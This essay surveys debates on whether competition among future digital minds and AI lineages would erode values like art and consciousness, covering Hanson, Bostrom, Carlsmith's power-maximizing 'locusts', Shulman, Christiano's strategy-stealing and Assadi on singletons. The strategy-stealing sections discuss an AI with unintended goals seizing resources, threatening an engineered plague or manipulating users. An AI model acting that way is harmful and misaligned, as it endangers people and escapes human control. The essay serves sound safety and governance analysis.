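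Bostrom takes seriously the objection that evolution produced the jokes and the dancing, so they must have some use. One theory is that they are displays, which prove a person's health or intelligence because they are hard to fake. Hanson explains much of human art and conversation in the same way. But digital agents might have easier ways to prove such qualities, such as letting a trusted inspector examine their code. Even if they did need displays that are hard to fake, those displays might not be enjoyable.

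Bostrom presents the scenarios as possibilities and does not estimate how likely they are. He concludes that if evolution did lead to them, the only remedy might be a singleton, a single decision-making order able to change which agents prosper.

### One lineage is enough

Schwitzgebel's *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* responds to Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), which asks what would give life meaning in a "plastic" world, where technology could provide almost anything immediately. Schwitzgebel argues that the world would not feel plastic for long. Even on the very generous assumption that our descendants could use 99.99 percent of the energy in a region expanding at 99.99 percent of the speed of light, their resources would be finite, and fast-reproducing lineages would be filling the region. A superintelligence that wanted to turn a mountain into candy might have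 to compete with ten thousand others that wanted to use it differently.

Agents who stay near the point of origin would notice the crowding first, because new territory at the frontier keeps getting further away from them.

Schwitzgebel guesses that futures without reproductive competition are unstable, because every lineage would have to restrain its growth forever, and a single one growing exponentially would restart the competition. Today's falling birth rates might be a lull in a longer cycle, so he doubts "that Malthus will be proved permanently wrong".

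This asymmetry exists, but it is strongest while resources are unclaimed. Once others own everything and can defend it, a new lineage can grow only by buying or seizing resources. A million agents that want to double every year cannot do so if nobody will sell them hardware and they cannot take it by force. Schwitzgebel's guess therefore depends partly on whether weapons and law can make ownership secure.

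### The premises and who rejects them

The three authors differ in detail, but their arguments share a structure.

1. Copying stays possible. Some agents can multiply, or build up wealth, faster than total resources grow, and some of them want to.
2. Values are inherited. A lineage that spends on surplus values keeps doing so, and therefore keeps growing more slowly than a lineage that doesn't.
3. Resources are contested. Lineages compete for the same matter and energy, and those that fall behind can lose what they hold.
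4. Nobody stops it. No agreement or authority restrains the copying or the competition for resources.

It follows that lineages that spend almost nothing on surplus values eventually hold nearly everything. This could take a few years or many billions, depending on how large the differences in growth are, which the premises don't specify.

Some opponents deny that agents would keep copying themselves until the surplus was gone. Hardware owners might prefer fewer, richer minds, as many human parents now prefer fewer children. Hanson replies that a minority who prefer more copies would be enough to use up the surplus, if their preference is heritable.

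Defenders of strategy-stealing accept that values are inherited but deny that values must affect growth. An agent that loves music could copy its most ruthless rival, reinvesting everything until the competition ended, and then spend its resources on music.

Whether resources stay contested depends heavily on how easily a star system can be defended in war. If defense is much easier than attack, slow growers may keep what they have already settled. A reader made this point in response to a 2025 talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith about locusts, agents that value expansion and resource use for their own sake. The reader estimated, though this is only one person's judgment, that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value. The reader still called for serious countermeasures if defense in space might not be strong enough.

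People who put their hopes in a treaty or a singleton reject the premise that nobody will stop selection. Hanson's own prediction applies only if there is no strong control, but he thinks weak control may be useless or even harmful. Limits on reproduction that vary from place to place favor whoever is best at avoiding them. If a government rations the right to reproduce according to political power, it favors those best at gaining political power.

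*AI Solution to Cultural Drift?* describes two more ordinary ways in which people might interfere. They might love AIs so much that they protect them from capitalism, as they protect humans in many ways, or they might hate and fear AIs too much to let them compete freely. Hanson sees both as dangers because he wants the selection to happen.

### Would anybody be conscious?

Bostrom's empty world requires that minds can be highly competent without being conscious, and that competition favors such minds. People might well mourn a universe that contained only machines that never felt anything, though few would mourn the loss of art among those machines.

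Carlsmith discusses whether digital minds could be conscious in Forethought's *Consciousness and Competition*, an interview from November 2025. He imagines a person who opens his own head and finds a computer made of gold. If the same program ran on a computer made of silver, the silver brain would behave identically. The program never checks which metal it runs on, so when the silver brain asks itself whether it is conscious, it would go through the same steps and give the same answer. Carlsmith adds that aliens might have chosen between the metals by tossing a coin. It would be strange to tell the person with the gold brain that he was conscious only because of the toss.

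Real brains may not be easy to rebuild in another material. For example, cells get their energy from a molecule called ATP, and an engineer who tried to replace it might have to redesign everything that depends on it. Another objection is that a simulated brain may feel nothing, just as a simulated rainstorm makes nobody wet. Carlsmith thinks this objection deserves more attention than supporters of digital consciousness usually give it, but he still finds it very plausible that digital components could support consciousness.

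The gold and silver brains run the same program, so the comparison is more useful for Hanson's uploads than for Bostrom's modules. But the argument doesn't apply to a mind that runs a different program, and competition would change even an upload's program by removing some parts and outsourcing their work to specialists.

Carlsmith roughly equates one human brain with 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. By 2025, Nvidia's installed AI chips already amounted to about four million brains on that measure, according to Forethought. Carlsmith expects biological brains eventually to perform a tiny fraction of all computation. If digital minds can be conscious, they could have most of the experience in the future, and selection against consciousness would remove most of it.

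In his talk, Carlsmith leaves open whether selection would eliminate consciousness. Consciousness might be like vacation in a demanding job, which an employer would abolish if the work went on as well without it. Alternatively, any intelligent agent that can model itself and examine its own thoughts may be conscious to some degree. Locusts would need these abilities to build spaceships and outthink their rivals. No accepted theory of consciousness settles the matter.

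### Whether life at subsistence is worth living

If the minds are conscious, their poverty need not make them miserable. Hanson writes in "This is the Dream Time" that our distant descendants will live near subsistence and still be "basically happy". The uploads in his book-length scenario mostly live and work in beautiful virtual surroundings, without hunger, illness or pain. They remember agreeing to be copied, and most are glad to exist.

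Whether this world is better than a richer one with fewer agents depends partly on whether one cares about the total value of lives or the average. Suppose a territory yields a billion units of resources a year and each agent needs one unit to subsist. It could support a billion agents at subsistence or a million agents with a thousand units each. If a life at subsistence has a value of 1 and a life with a thousand units has a value of 100, the poor world has the higher total, a billion compared with 100 million, but the rich world has the higher average. If a life at subsistence had a value of −1 instead, the poor world's total value would be negative, and it would be worse than the rich world by both measures.

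Whether this outcome is good therefore depends on whether the uploads' lives would be good, and their own opinion is less reliable evidence of that than it seems. Selection favors minds willing to be copied and to work for little. Some may be willing because they enjoy their lives, and others because they have low standards or a strong drive to continue. A participant in one online discussion of Hanson's scenario recalled claims that experimenters can make mice want brain stimulation even though it hurts them. If minds can want things they don't enjoy, a mind may eagerly accept a life that is bad for it. Another reader in that discussion thought that Hanson usually defended his view differently, by saying that poor people do in fact smile.

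Hanson also complains in *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* that critics who see little value in Malthusian minds are dismissing almost all animals, and almost all humans who lived until a few centuries ago. This is a fair point about humans, since poor farmers had friends, children and songs, and their lives were plausibly worth living. But Bostrom's scenarios are about minds that have lost such things through selection, which had not had the chance to remove them from human nature.

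Subsistence may also be harsher than a low but steady wage. Hanson says in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* that digital minds at subsistence could succumb to poverty, disease and war as easily as our ancestors did. One of his readers asked whether these, especially disease, would be easy to prevent in a virtual world. Perhaps they would, but once the total population stops growing, one lineage can expand only if another shrinks, whether by making fewer copies, switching some off or losing a war. Hanson concedes in *dreamtime drift* that in 2009 he had not thought enough about how hard and painful a return to stronger selection might be.

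### Why Hanson wants selection back

Hanson now welcomes the prospect that others fear, because he thinks the alternative is worse. He believes the world's dominant culture has too little variety and faces too little competition, so its norms drift at random and come to harm it. His main example is falling birth rates. He says a competitive economy of digital minds would restore the missing selection, and that people should be eager for it.

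A reader asked why humanity should not stay in the dreamtime, if life above subsistence is better. Hanson answered that nobody knows how to stay just a little maladaptive. He thinks drift will keep making the culture more dysfunctional, and that only selection can stop it. This is a serious reply if drift has no other cure, but Hanson himself likes another possible fix, a system of government that uses betting markets to pursue a long-term goal. He thinks people should pursue such reforms, although they all seem long shots to him. Even if some selection were necessary, it would not follow that incomes must fall to subsistence.

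He also has an argument for people who do not want such strange successors. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he counts as "genes" anything that shapes the behavior of a person and their descendants, including culture. AIs that learn from humans would then carry human genes and count as human descendants. Natural selection favors creatures that care about their descendants, however different. He calls instincts that make people fight their descendants "a huge evolutionary mistake".

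One critic questioned why anyone should care about being favored by natural selection. The distant ancestors of mammals are all extinct, and mice are among their descendants. The critic asked why one of those ancestors, if it could have foreseen this, should have cared whether the small furry animals of the future descended from it or from a lizard. Hanson's argument explains which attitudes tend to spread, but not why anyone who lacks them should adopt them.

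A reader of *Don't Enslave Digital Minds* suggested a different standard: descendants may change a great deal as long as something their ancestors valued survives. A Stone Age hunter who saw the modern world would understand little of it, but would recognize families, love and beauty, and might still care about such a future. The hunter would feel differently about a world of spotless empty houses kept by machines that wanted only to clean.

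In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, part of an online reading group on a book by Bostrom, Hanson asks people to look at a future era from the point of view of its typical residents before rejecting it. He wants them to learn what those residents enjoy and are proud of, and how they would criticize the present. If people still want to disown their descendants after that, Hanson says he cannot confidently tell them they are wrong.

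### What competition might preserve

Carlsmith looks for good things that even locusts would need. He regrets the name "locust", which suggests a mindless pest, and considers "power maximizer" as a replacement. These agents would keep learning and inventing, because knowledge brings power. But good traits that go with power under ordinary conditions can be lost when somebody pushes hard for power alone. For example, honesty may help a moderately ambitious person's career, but a population under intense selection for power would keep it only where it still increased power.

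Cooperation has a good chance of surviving selection, since agents that can keep promises avoid destructive fights and can carry out larger projects. But a cooperative civilization could still treat the weak mercilessly because, as Carlsmith notes, cooperation may not extend to those with little to offer in return.

Carlsmith is less hopeful about beauty. Some people think beauty is simply good function, as in a gazelle that evolution has shaped for running, but he replies that missiles work well and are not very beautiful. Agents with goals might always have some pleasure if pleasure is closely connected with getting what one wants, but nobody knows how close the connection is.

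Variety could be an unexpected advantage of the competitive world. A universe filled with copies of one perfect object, whether a paperclip or a blissful mind, seems monotonous to many people. Competitors that keep adapting to each other might instead form something like an ecosystem, with many ways of life and constant change. That would resemble nature today, which contains both beauty and a great deal of suffering. Carlsmith concludes that unrestrained competition might be acceptable, but that a terrible outcome is plausible enough that people should not simply let it happen.

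Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* is about the worry that people who can have everything will resemble bored, spoiled children, with nothing difficult or important left to do. In *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia*, Schwitzgebel replies that agents competing for limited resources would at least have plenty to strive for. They might also work together on vast and beautiful projects, since evolution often rewards cooperation.

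This benefit requires somebody to experience the striving, so it would be absent from Bostrom's world of unconscious modules. It also does not require living at subsistence level. People today find purpose in raising children, doing research and competing in sports for prizes they do not need, and a society that kept its surplus could set itself similar hard tasks.

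## The view that good values can keep pace with ruthless ones

Agents with surplus values fall behind only if they spend on those values while others are still growing. In the earlier example, the lineage that spent a tenth of its gains on music held about 0.6 percent of the total after a hundred years. If it had postponed its music until then, it would have grown as fast as its rival and owned half, with about 170 times as much to spend.

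### Eudaimonians and Locusts

Carl Shulman applied this idea to space in a September 2012 blog post. He imagined two neighboring civilizations that begin settling an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to use star systems to support large numbers of people with rich, happy lives. The Locusts want only to expand as quickly as possible, and their settlements contain much less happiness, or more misery than happiness. If the Locusts were bound to take nearly everything, nobody could do much about it. But if the two sides split the reachable universe evenly and wasted nothing, the result could be half as good as if the Eudaimonians had it all.

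Shulman thought the Eudaimonians would be almost as competitive as their ruthless rivals. They could expand at close to the maximum speed until they reached the most distant galaxies within range, and only then spend anything on welfare.

The Eudaimonians' probes would have to carry slightly more than the Locusts' probes. A probe that travels between stars and builds copies of itself already needs an AI to run it, star charts and a vast library of technology, perhaps many exabytes of data (an exabyte is a billion gigabytes). The Eudaimonians must add an instruction to produce welfare at the end. It could describe the intended result in detail or tell the probe to obey orders that will arrive later from behind the frontier. Shulman guessed that this might add a billionth to the data. Since engines, factories and shielding could weigh far more than the data storage, he put the loss of speed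 at perhaps one part in a trillion.

The Eudaimonians then travel 9,999,999,999.99 light-years in the time the Locusts travel ten billion. At nearly the speed of light, they arrive less than four days late after ten billion years. Uneven gaps between stars, meteorite impacts and radiation from exploding stars would delay some probes much longer.

### How large a handicap matters

A tiny handicap would let the Locusts surround the Eudaimonians only in a race far longer than the reachable universe allows. Shulman supposed that the civilizations start ten light-years apart. With a handicap of one in a trillion, the Eudaimonians would be a trillion light-years behind after a trillion trillion light-years, and the Locusts would have surrounded them long before that.

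A simple calculation shows how much of a speed disadvantage Shulman's argument allows. In the direction facing away from the Locusts, the Eudaimonians start ten light-years ahead. If they are slower by a fraction ε, they lose ε light-years of that lead for every light-year they travel, so the lead is gone after 10/ε light-years. Beyond that distance, the Locusts arrive first in every direction.

| Speed handicap | Distance at which a ten-light-year lead is gone |
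|---|---|
| One in a trillion | 10 trillion light-years |
| One in a billion | 10 billion light-years |
| One in a million | 10 million light-years |
| One in a hundred | 1,000 light-years |

On Ord's estimate, the reachable universe has a radius of 16.5 billion light-years, about 1/600 of the first distance in the table. Shulman's conclusion would therefore largely hold if he had underestimated the handicap by a factor of several hundred, but not by a factor of a million. A handicap of one percent would confine the Eudaimonians to a small part of the Milky Way, unless they had a much longer lead or random delays outweighed the difference. The size of the universe thus protects them only against very small handicaps, and the argument depends mostly on the claim that a good purpose barely handicaps a probe.

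### Keeping the purpose and knowing when to stop

Selection does not preserve an instruction that does nothing for a probe during its journey. If a copying error deleted the instruction, the altered probe would travel and multiply as well as before, or very slightly better. Shulman replied that computers resist such errors far better than animals do, because they can compare several copies of the same data and use error-correcting codes. For example, a probe could store each bit three times and use the majority value. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of flipping before the next check, the chance that at least two flip and make the majority wrong is about three in a trillion. With seven copies, the chance of a wrong majority is less than one in ten billion trillion.

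This protects the instruction from accidents, but it does less to stop an intelligent probe from reconsidering its purpose or a rival from rewriting the instruction. One of Shulman's readers said the argument needed several assumptions, including that no mutants succeed.

The Eudaimonians also have to avoid wasting the resources they are racing for. Shulman imagined Locust machines behind the frontier taking whole solar systems apart to build many-stage rockets, each with a one-in-ten-trillion chance of catching up with it. Others might dismantle clusters of galaxies to build telescopes, and send advice to the frontier that briefly raised its speed by one part in a trillion. The Eudaimonians would do similar things at first, wherever the extra territory was worth more than the resources they used up. But as space fills up, each probe can have fewer descendants, so a gain in speed is worth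 less. There is nothing to race for beyond the last systems they settle, so they can keep those whole.

A reader agreed that patient competitors could end up with a large share of the unburned resources, but warned that this takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman answered that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a human who has it. That is true once the probe has left, but somebody first has to decide to build it and choose its instructions, and the post says little about how that would happen.

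Another reader wondered who would pay for such a project, since the happiness would exist billions of light-years from the people who funded it. Shulman thought the Locusts would have more trouble finding support. Launching the first probes takes a huge effort, and few people would support a plan to fill the universe with machines that only make more machines. Probes with a further purpose can offer their backers a defensive buffer, scientific information, or resources sent back from nearby stars. This is a good reason to doubt that people would create Locusts deliberately, but it is little evidence about whether selection could produce them.

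The same reader asked whether the race itself might cause great suffering, for example if every probe that ran out of energy felt as if it were starving. Shulman replied that probes and factories are mostly machinery that does little computing, so minds created later for their own sake would far outnumber the minds involved in the race. The reader then conceded that they had been at least somewhat too pessimistic.

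### Stealing a rival's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano stated a similar idea more generally. He was thinking mainly about competition between humans and AI systems on Earth. He supposed that an AI with goals its makers never intended controls 1 percent of the world's resources and that humans control the other 99 percent. One might hope that humans would then decide how at least 99 percent of the universe is used.

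The argument for this comes from earlier work by Jessica Taylor on coalitions. If humans are divided into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI, and every group can gain influence as effectively as the AI does, then the hundred competitors are in the same position and should on average end up with equal shares. Christiano assumes that for any strategy the AI could use to shape the distant future, a group of humans of similar size has an equivalent strategy that wins them about as much "flexible influence". He calls the influence flexible because they can decide later how to use it, which matters because people don't yet know what they want in the long run.

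The term "strategy-stealing" comes from the mathematics of games. In some board games an extra move never hurts, so if the second player had a sure way to win, the first player could make any opening move and then use the same method. Both players would then win, which is impossible, so the second player has no such method. Christiano's version is less definite. He argues that copying is plausible for most ways of gathering resources, because a well-intentioned AI can do exactly what its rival does but put the money into a different bank account.

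A minority cannot easily copy some strategies. For example, an agent can gain by preferring to work with others who share its values, but it gains less when those values are rare. Other strategies may be impossible to copy. Christiano mentions a parliament whose obscure rules happen to favor one set of values, where the losing side's best hope may be to set up a different parliament.

Carlsmith expects human labor to be hopelessly uncompetitive with advanced AI, but AI systems might still compete on behalf of human values if they reliably do what people want. In his July 2025 talk, he separates labor from the values that direct it and from the things those values are about. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, for example, the parents supply the values, the guard supplies the labor, and the children are what the parents care about.

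### Why patience helps

The strategy suits agents who care about the distant future, because they lose little by waiting. Agents who want comfort now must spend now, and so lose influence to those who save. In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), Christiano had already rejected the common view that the world is falling toward a "Darwinian attractor of cutthroat competition". His median expectation was a future much more altruistic than the present.

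*Should we expect the future to be good*, a paper published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, challenges all three premises of that argument and concludes that we should be deeply uncertain. It also recasts the argument as a contrast between people who care about the long term and people who care about the short term. Christiano mostly contrasted altruists with egoists, which would make his first premise much less plausible. The change matters because patience helps anyone with distant goals, including an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips, and that AI may find it easier to save than humans do.

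Christiano discusses this problem in the 2019 post. If the AI puts all of its 1 percent into influencing the future, while humans put in only a tenth of their 99 percent, the AI supplies 1 unit out of 10.9 and might end up with about 9 percent of the influence instead of 1. Christiano thinks the AI gains this advantage only once, and that the majority might reverse it, for example by taxing savers.

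In the comments on *The strategy-stealing assumption*, the computer engineer Wei Dai objected that even a one-time advantage could deprive humanity of much of the universe's potential value. People might wish, after enough thought, that they had cared more about the long term from the start. Wei Dai also thought the proposal conflicted with itself, because an AI that respects its user's present wishes will also respect the user's mistakes, and one likely mistake is failing to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it. Christiano answered that the AI he had in mind would gather resources using everything a rival AI knew about which ones were worth having, while keeping the user in control. But he agreed that people might misunderstand or neglect the long term. He was especially worried that they would hand their resources to an AI with other goals because it seemed a good idea at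 the time.

Christiano's post lists eleven ways the assumption could fail, and concludes that it "isn't really true" but is a good enough approximation to reason with. The first failure, which he considers the most important, is that people may be able to build powerful AI but not make it serve their purposes. They would then have no way to copy a rival whose strategy is to build powerful AI. The other failures are more relevant to a civilization that has solved this problem and still has to compete.

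### When good values are a handicap

Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of harmful competition that people often confuse. In one kind, everyone involved would welcome an enforceable agreement to limit the competition. Two countries in an arms race, for example, would both prefer smaller arsenals, and each builds weapons only because the other does. Two civilizations racing for the stars might likewise burn resources that both would rather keep. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that better technology for making and keeping promises will help in these cases.

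An agreement of this kind cannot help if one side likes the contest. A paperclip maximizer has good reason to accept a truce, because every galaxy burned as fuel is one it cannot turn into paperclips. Carlsmith imagines locusts that consume a galaxy to reach the next one perhaps 1 percent faster. They value the burning, so nobody can offer them anything in return for slowing down. The same applies to weapons, which they would happily build forever.

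By the calculation above, a lead of ten light-years would not last long against a rival that moved 1 percent faster. The Eudaimonians could steal the rival's strategy and burn their galaxies too, but if keeping up meant burning 99 percent of each one, they would finish with half of the territory and only 1 percent of its resources, or half a percent of the original total. Whether burning a galaxy would add that much speed depends on fuel and physics, and Carlsmith says he is no expert on that.

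Locusts are an extreme case, and Carlsmith admits that they are a slightly unfair choice of rival because they want exactly what everyone else hopes to avoid. It would be astonishing if the assumption held against every possible set of values. But he also describes several handicaps that do not depend on such an unusual rival.

Moral constraints are the most familiar problem for the assumption that good values can keep pace with ruthless ones. A good agent may refuse to lie, steal or kill even when it would gain by doing so. Christiano thinks strong scruples about how to acquire resources probably make this assumption false, unless the scrupulous majority can agree to crush anyone who lacks them. The most competitive way to run a society might also involve tyranny, exploitation or suffering. Someone who wants to prevent suffering cannot copy that method and expect to make up for it later,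 because copying it already causes suffering. Liberal societies have competed well for about a century, but Carlsmith thinks this is too little evidence about all possible political systems.

People may also have to protect others who are easy to hurt. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release an engineered plague, and a civilization of machines with no humans to look after could ignore the threat. Christiano suggests storing humans safely and reviving them later, though he thinks most people would hate a world where this was necessary. He adds that machines depend on complex infrastructure, which could also be a weakness. Manipulation may be harder to guard against than violence. If an AI's goal is to do whatever a particular person wants, a rival can redirect the AI by changing that person's mind. People could prevent this by not talking to each other, but they may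 be less willing to do that than to live behind strong walls.

Some agents may not care what their successors value, so they can skip the effort of controlling it. Christiano compares two sixteenth-century nobles. One had very specific wishes for the future and could do little to bring them about, while the other trusted later generations to be wiser and needed only to avoid disaster. Christiano is closer to the second noble about human generations, since his own values exist because earlier people let theirs be replaced. He therefore sees human value drift as less of a loss. The competitive problem remains, because a lineage that guards its values must spend resources on doing so, while its rivals spend the same resources on growth.

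Finally, a careful agent may start late. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, commented on Carlsmith's talk that a race to launch probes could disadvantage agents who want to reflect first. In Shulman's example, a late start could matter far more than the mass of the instructions. If both sides travel at nearly the speed of light from homes ten light-years apart, and the Eudaimonians launch eleven years later, the Locusts are ahead by at least a year in every direction. Random delays on the way might obscure a lead that small, but they would matter less if the Eudaimonians spent ten thousand years on moral philosophy before launching.

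### Threats that only one side can make

All these handicaps affect how well an agent gathers resources. Wei Dai's *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn’t work even for consequentialists* (2026) describes one that comes from a willingness to risk ruin and can affect agents who care only about outcomes and have the same powers as their rivals.

In Wei Dai's example, A and B play a game that either one of them wins or both lose. A values its own victory at 3, B's victory at 2, and a loss for both at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and the other two outcomes at 0. A moves first and can press a button, surrender and let B win, or pass. Pressing the button ends the game, with a 60 percent chance that A wins and a 40 percent chance that both lose. If A passes, B gets the same choices, with a 60 percent chance of winning if it presses the button. If both pass, each has a 50 percent chance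 of winning.

If A passes, B will press, because pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B and passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. A can foresee this. It would get 2 if B won and nothing if B's gamble failed, so passing is worth only 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 to A. Pressing first is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to A, and surrender is worth 2. A therefore surrenders, although it would have expected 2.5 if it could have trusted B to pass.

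Nobody presses the button, and the outcome wastes nothing. B wins because it minds the risk less, and A cannot copy that without changing what it cares about. Moving second would not help A. If B moved first, it would know that A would later pass, since passing is worth 2.5 to A and pressing only 1.8. B would therefore press at once, and A's expected value would fall to 1.2.

The result depends on how bad A thinks B's victory would be. A surrenders only because it values that victory at more than 1.8, or 60 percent of the value of its own. If B were a locust and its victory were worth nothing to A, A would press the button itself and accept a 40 percent chance of ruin. So an agent may have to make concessions to a rival it can tolerate, or gamble against one it considers terrible.

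Christiano's post gives a simpler version, in which 99 percent of agents want X and 1 percent want Y. The minority might threaten to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority gains nothing by making the same threat, because it has more to lose. Christiano says he has no strong view on how serious this problem is, but he thinks it could be a big deal.

Taylor's symmetry argument doesn't cover such cases because it assumes that the competitors divide a fixed total. In Wei Dai's game, the total value to both players is 5 if B wins, 3 if A wins and 0 if both lose. Greenblatt replied in the discussion of Wei Dai's post that if people had almost completely solved AI alignment, the contest would be close to fixed-sum for those who care mainly about long-run resources, with a few notable exceptions. He also expected negotiation to be fairly easy because he thought strongly locust-like values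 were not that likely. Wei Dai answered that wars could destroy much of what the competitors were dividing, and that easy negotiation would not restore equality. In his game, the more cautious side loses even though negotiation succeeds perfectly.

I don't expect every reckless agent to profit from threatening to destroy everything. The threat has to be believable, and making it gives all the other agents a reason to disarm the threatener first. Christiano points out that a majority that can stop a dangerous minority doesn't have to copy it.

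### Whether locusts would ever get started

The most serious handicap arises only if a locust exists. Shulman said that nobody has an obvious reason to build one. A new locust would also start with few resources, among rivals with strong reasons to stop it. A questioner at Carlsmith's talk suggested that a civilization could therefore allow every kind of value except a few dangerous ones. Carlsmith agreed that this would make the problem much smaller if locusts were the only serious exception, but he wanted to check the other handicaps one by one.

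He also described how locusts might emerge without anyone planning them. Agents need power and resources for almost any purpose. Those who begin to enjoy gaining them for their own sake may gain slightly more, so selection can push a population toward locust-like values by small steps. Another questioner noted that the first locusts would be only half-locusts, which might make them harder to recognize. This process works only on agents whose values can change, so Shulman's error correction would slow it, but it would not help with agents who never wanted their values fixed.

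The earlier estimate that unchecked locusts would reduce the future's expected value by about 20 percent comes from Greenblatt. He thinks there is about an 80 percent chance that space favors defense in most respects, meaning roughly that whoever reaches resources first can easily defend them. The estimate follows if locusts destroy almost nothing of value when space favors defense and almost everything of value when it doesn't. Greenblatt gives the 80 percent as his own judgment and does not derive it from a model of space warfare.

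The 20 percent is best read as the chance that good agents could not protect what they had, rather than the expected share of territory lost. Even with strong defenses, locusts would keep whatever they reached first. If they took a tenth of the territory when defenses held and all of it when defenses failed, the expected loss would be 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1, or 28 percent. If nobody ever created locusts, the loss would be zero.

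Greenblatt's estimate covers only part of the loss from competition. He considers the race to launch probes and vacuum decay comparable dangers. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a lower-energy state, which would spread at nearly the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. He puts the chance that agents in our universe could trigger it at around 40 percent. An agent with very few resources but the means to trigger it would hold something like Wei Dai's button, and secure borders would not protect against it.

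### Postponed spending has to remain possible

Waiting is worthwhile only if the agent that waits still owns the resources it saved at the end. A lineage can still grow by conquest after the last unclaimed galaxy is taken, even though the Eudaimonians might have expected the race to end then. If attack is easy, the first civilization to devote its factories to music becomes the easiest to conquer, so each has a reason to keep postponing its music. If a civilization can reliably defend itself with a small part of its resources, it no longer has that reason and can use the rest as it likes.

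Shulman considered what the Eudaimonians could do if their hold on a star system was insecure. They might have to give up very long plans, such as drawing energy from it over trillions of years so that they could compute more efficiently in a colder universe. But they could still use its resources quickly for computation, and the distances between stars might give them time to do so. This would save part of the value but lose all the expected gains from waiting, including the trillionfold increase in computation that Ord calculated. A civilization that expects to lose its star in a thousand years does better to use its resources now, but while it does, it falls behind any neighbor that is still using its resources to grow.

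## The view that competition can be limited by agreement or control

If two neighbors keep growing only because each fears the other, both would gain from a rule that let them stop. People who hope such rules can work expect selection against surplus values by default, but think strong enough institutions could override it.

### What a singleton would have to control

The most powerful institution of this kind would be a singleton. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine that did little except keep the peace. A singleton doesn't need a central office. Bostrom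 would also count all advanced cultures together as a singleton if they came to share the same basic values, or adopted a moral code that required them to favor others who followed it.

Such an order could change which values spread by "deliberately reshaping the fitness function", which means changing what helps an agent multiply. In the first section's example, one lineage doubles every year, and the other grows by 90 percent because it spends a tenth of its gains on music. If a singleton taxed away a tenth of every lineage's gains but exempted any lineage that spent the same amount on music, both would grow by 90 percent a year, and the music lovers would keep their half of the total.

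The tax works only if nobody can avoid it, so the singleton would have to know about all copying, even on hidden hardware. It would have to examine new kinds of agent before anyone ran them in large numbers, because the first locusts may look fairly harmless. It would also have to decide who may settle which star, because otherwise the fastest settlers could take most of the territory without a war.

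Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to city-states, nations and international organizations. Surveillance and reliable lie detection might continue the trend, while cryptography might make central control harder.

### Assadi's three conditions

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Guive Assadi, a researcher at the Center for the Governance of AI, considers a wider range of solutions. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is farming. Farmers got more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers did, so they became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. But early farmers were less well fed and suffered more disease than hunter-gatherers. The writer Jared Diamond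 called the change the worst mistake in human history, but Assadi replies that it wasn't really a mistake, since nobody chose it.

He argues that any one of three conditions could in principle prevent an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that bring an advantage but that people do not want. Independent states could achieve the same through strong multilateral coordination. Or defense could become so much easier than attack that each community could ignore its competitors. Without any of these, Assadi sees no way to avoid an evolutionary future, so its probability is at least

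P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

This is only a lower bound because a condition can hold and still not help. A world government might govern badly, for example.

Assadi's paper gives no probability for any of the conditions. In Hear This Idea's *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future*, an interview about the paper, he says that multiplying his own estimates gives roughly one tenth. Someone who gave each condition a 54 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones had failed, would get about the same result (0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46 ≈ 0.1). Someone who gave two of the conditions a 50 percent chance each would have to be more than 99.6 percent sure of the other to bring the bound below one in a thousand.

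### World government

Assadi thinks the historical trend supports either prediction. States have become much larger, but none has ever ruled the whole world. A world government might form gradually as countries handed over their powers, or one country might conquer the rest. The industrial revolution raised Britain's share of world output from about 1 percent to about 15 percent, and a similar jump could take a country from 15 percent today to 95. Even then, it might not be able to conquer countries with nuclear weapons. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons give it far more than a twentieth of South Korea's influence.

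Jebari and Adler (2025) are more confident. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, they argue that several prominent theories of international relations predict global institutions able to settle disputes and reduce rivalry between great powers. The political scientist Alexander Wendt, for example, thinks a world state is inevitable because people and states want others to respect them as equals, and only a world state can guarantee this. He guesses it will take about 200 years. Another scholar, Daniel Deudney, prefers a system without a central world state, in which nobody could use weapons of mass destruction unless several separate authorities agreed.

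The Cato Institute's *Cosmopolitan Case against World Government* says a world government is unlikely in the near future, and has become less likely since the Russia-Ukraine war and the rise of nationalist movements. That is compatible with Wendt's guess, but 200 years may be too long to wait, because on Nachtrieb and Smith's figures, energy use growing at 15 percent a year would reach the Sun's entire output in about that time. Wendt's theory also depends on what humans want from one another, and digital agents may not want the same things.

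### Coordination without a government

Assadi's favorite example of coordination comes from the fishers of Alanya in Turkey, whom the economist Elinor Ostrom studied. In the 1970s they divided the water into numbered places, drew lots, and moved one place each day. Anyone who fished in the wrong place met the person whose turn it was, so the fishers could enforce the system without police. It helped that a cheat was easy to see and no stronger than the neighbors, which might not be true of a settlement around another star.

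Even rational rivals can fail to reach an agreement that both would prefer to fighting. If two states agree that one of them has a 60 percent chance of winning a war, they could divide the disputed territory 60 to 40 and avoid the destruction. But states often disagree about the odds, because proving their strength would mean revealing military secrets. And once the stronger state has its 60 percent, it can use its new resources to demand more.

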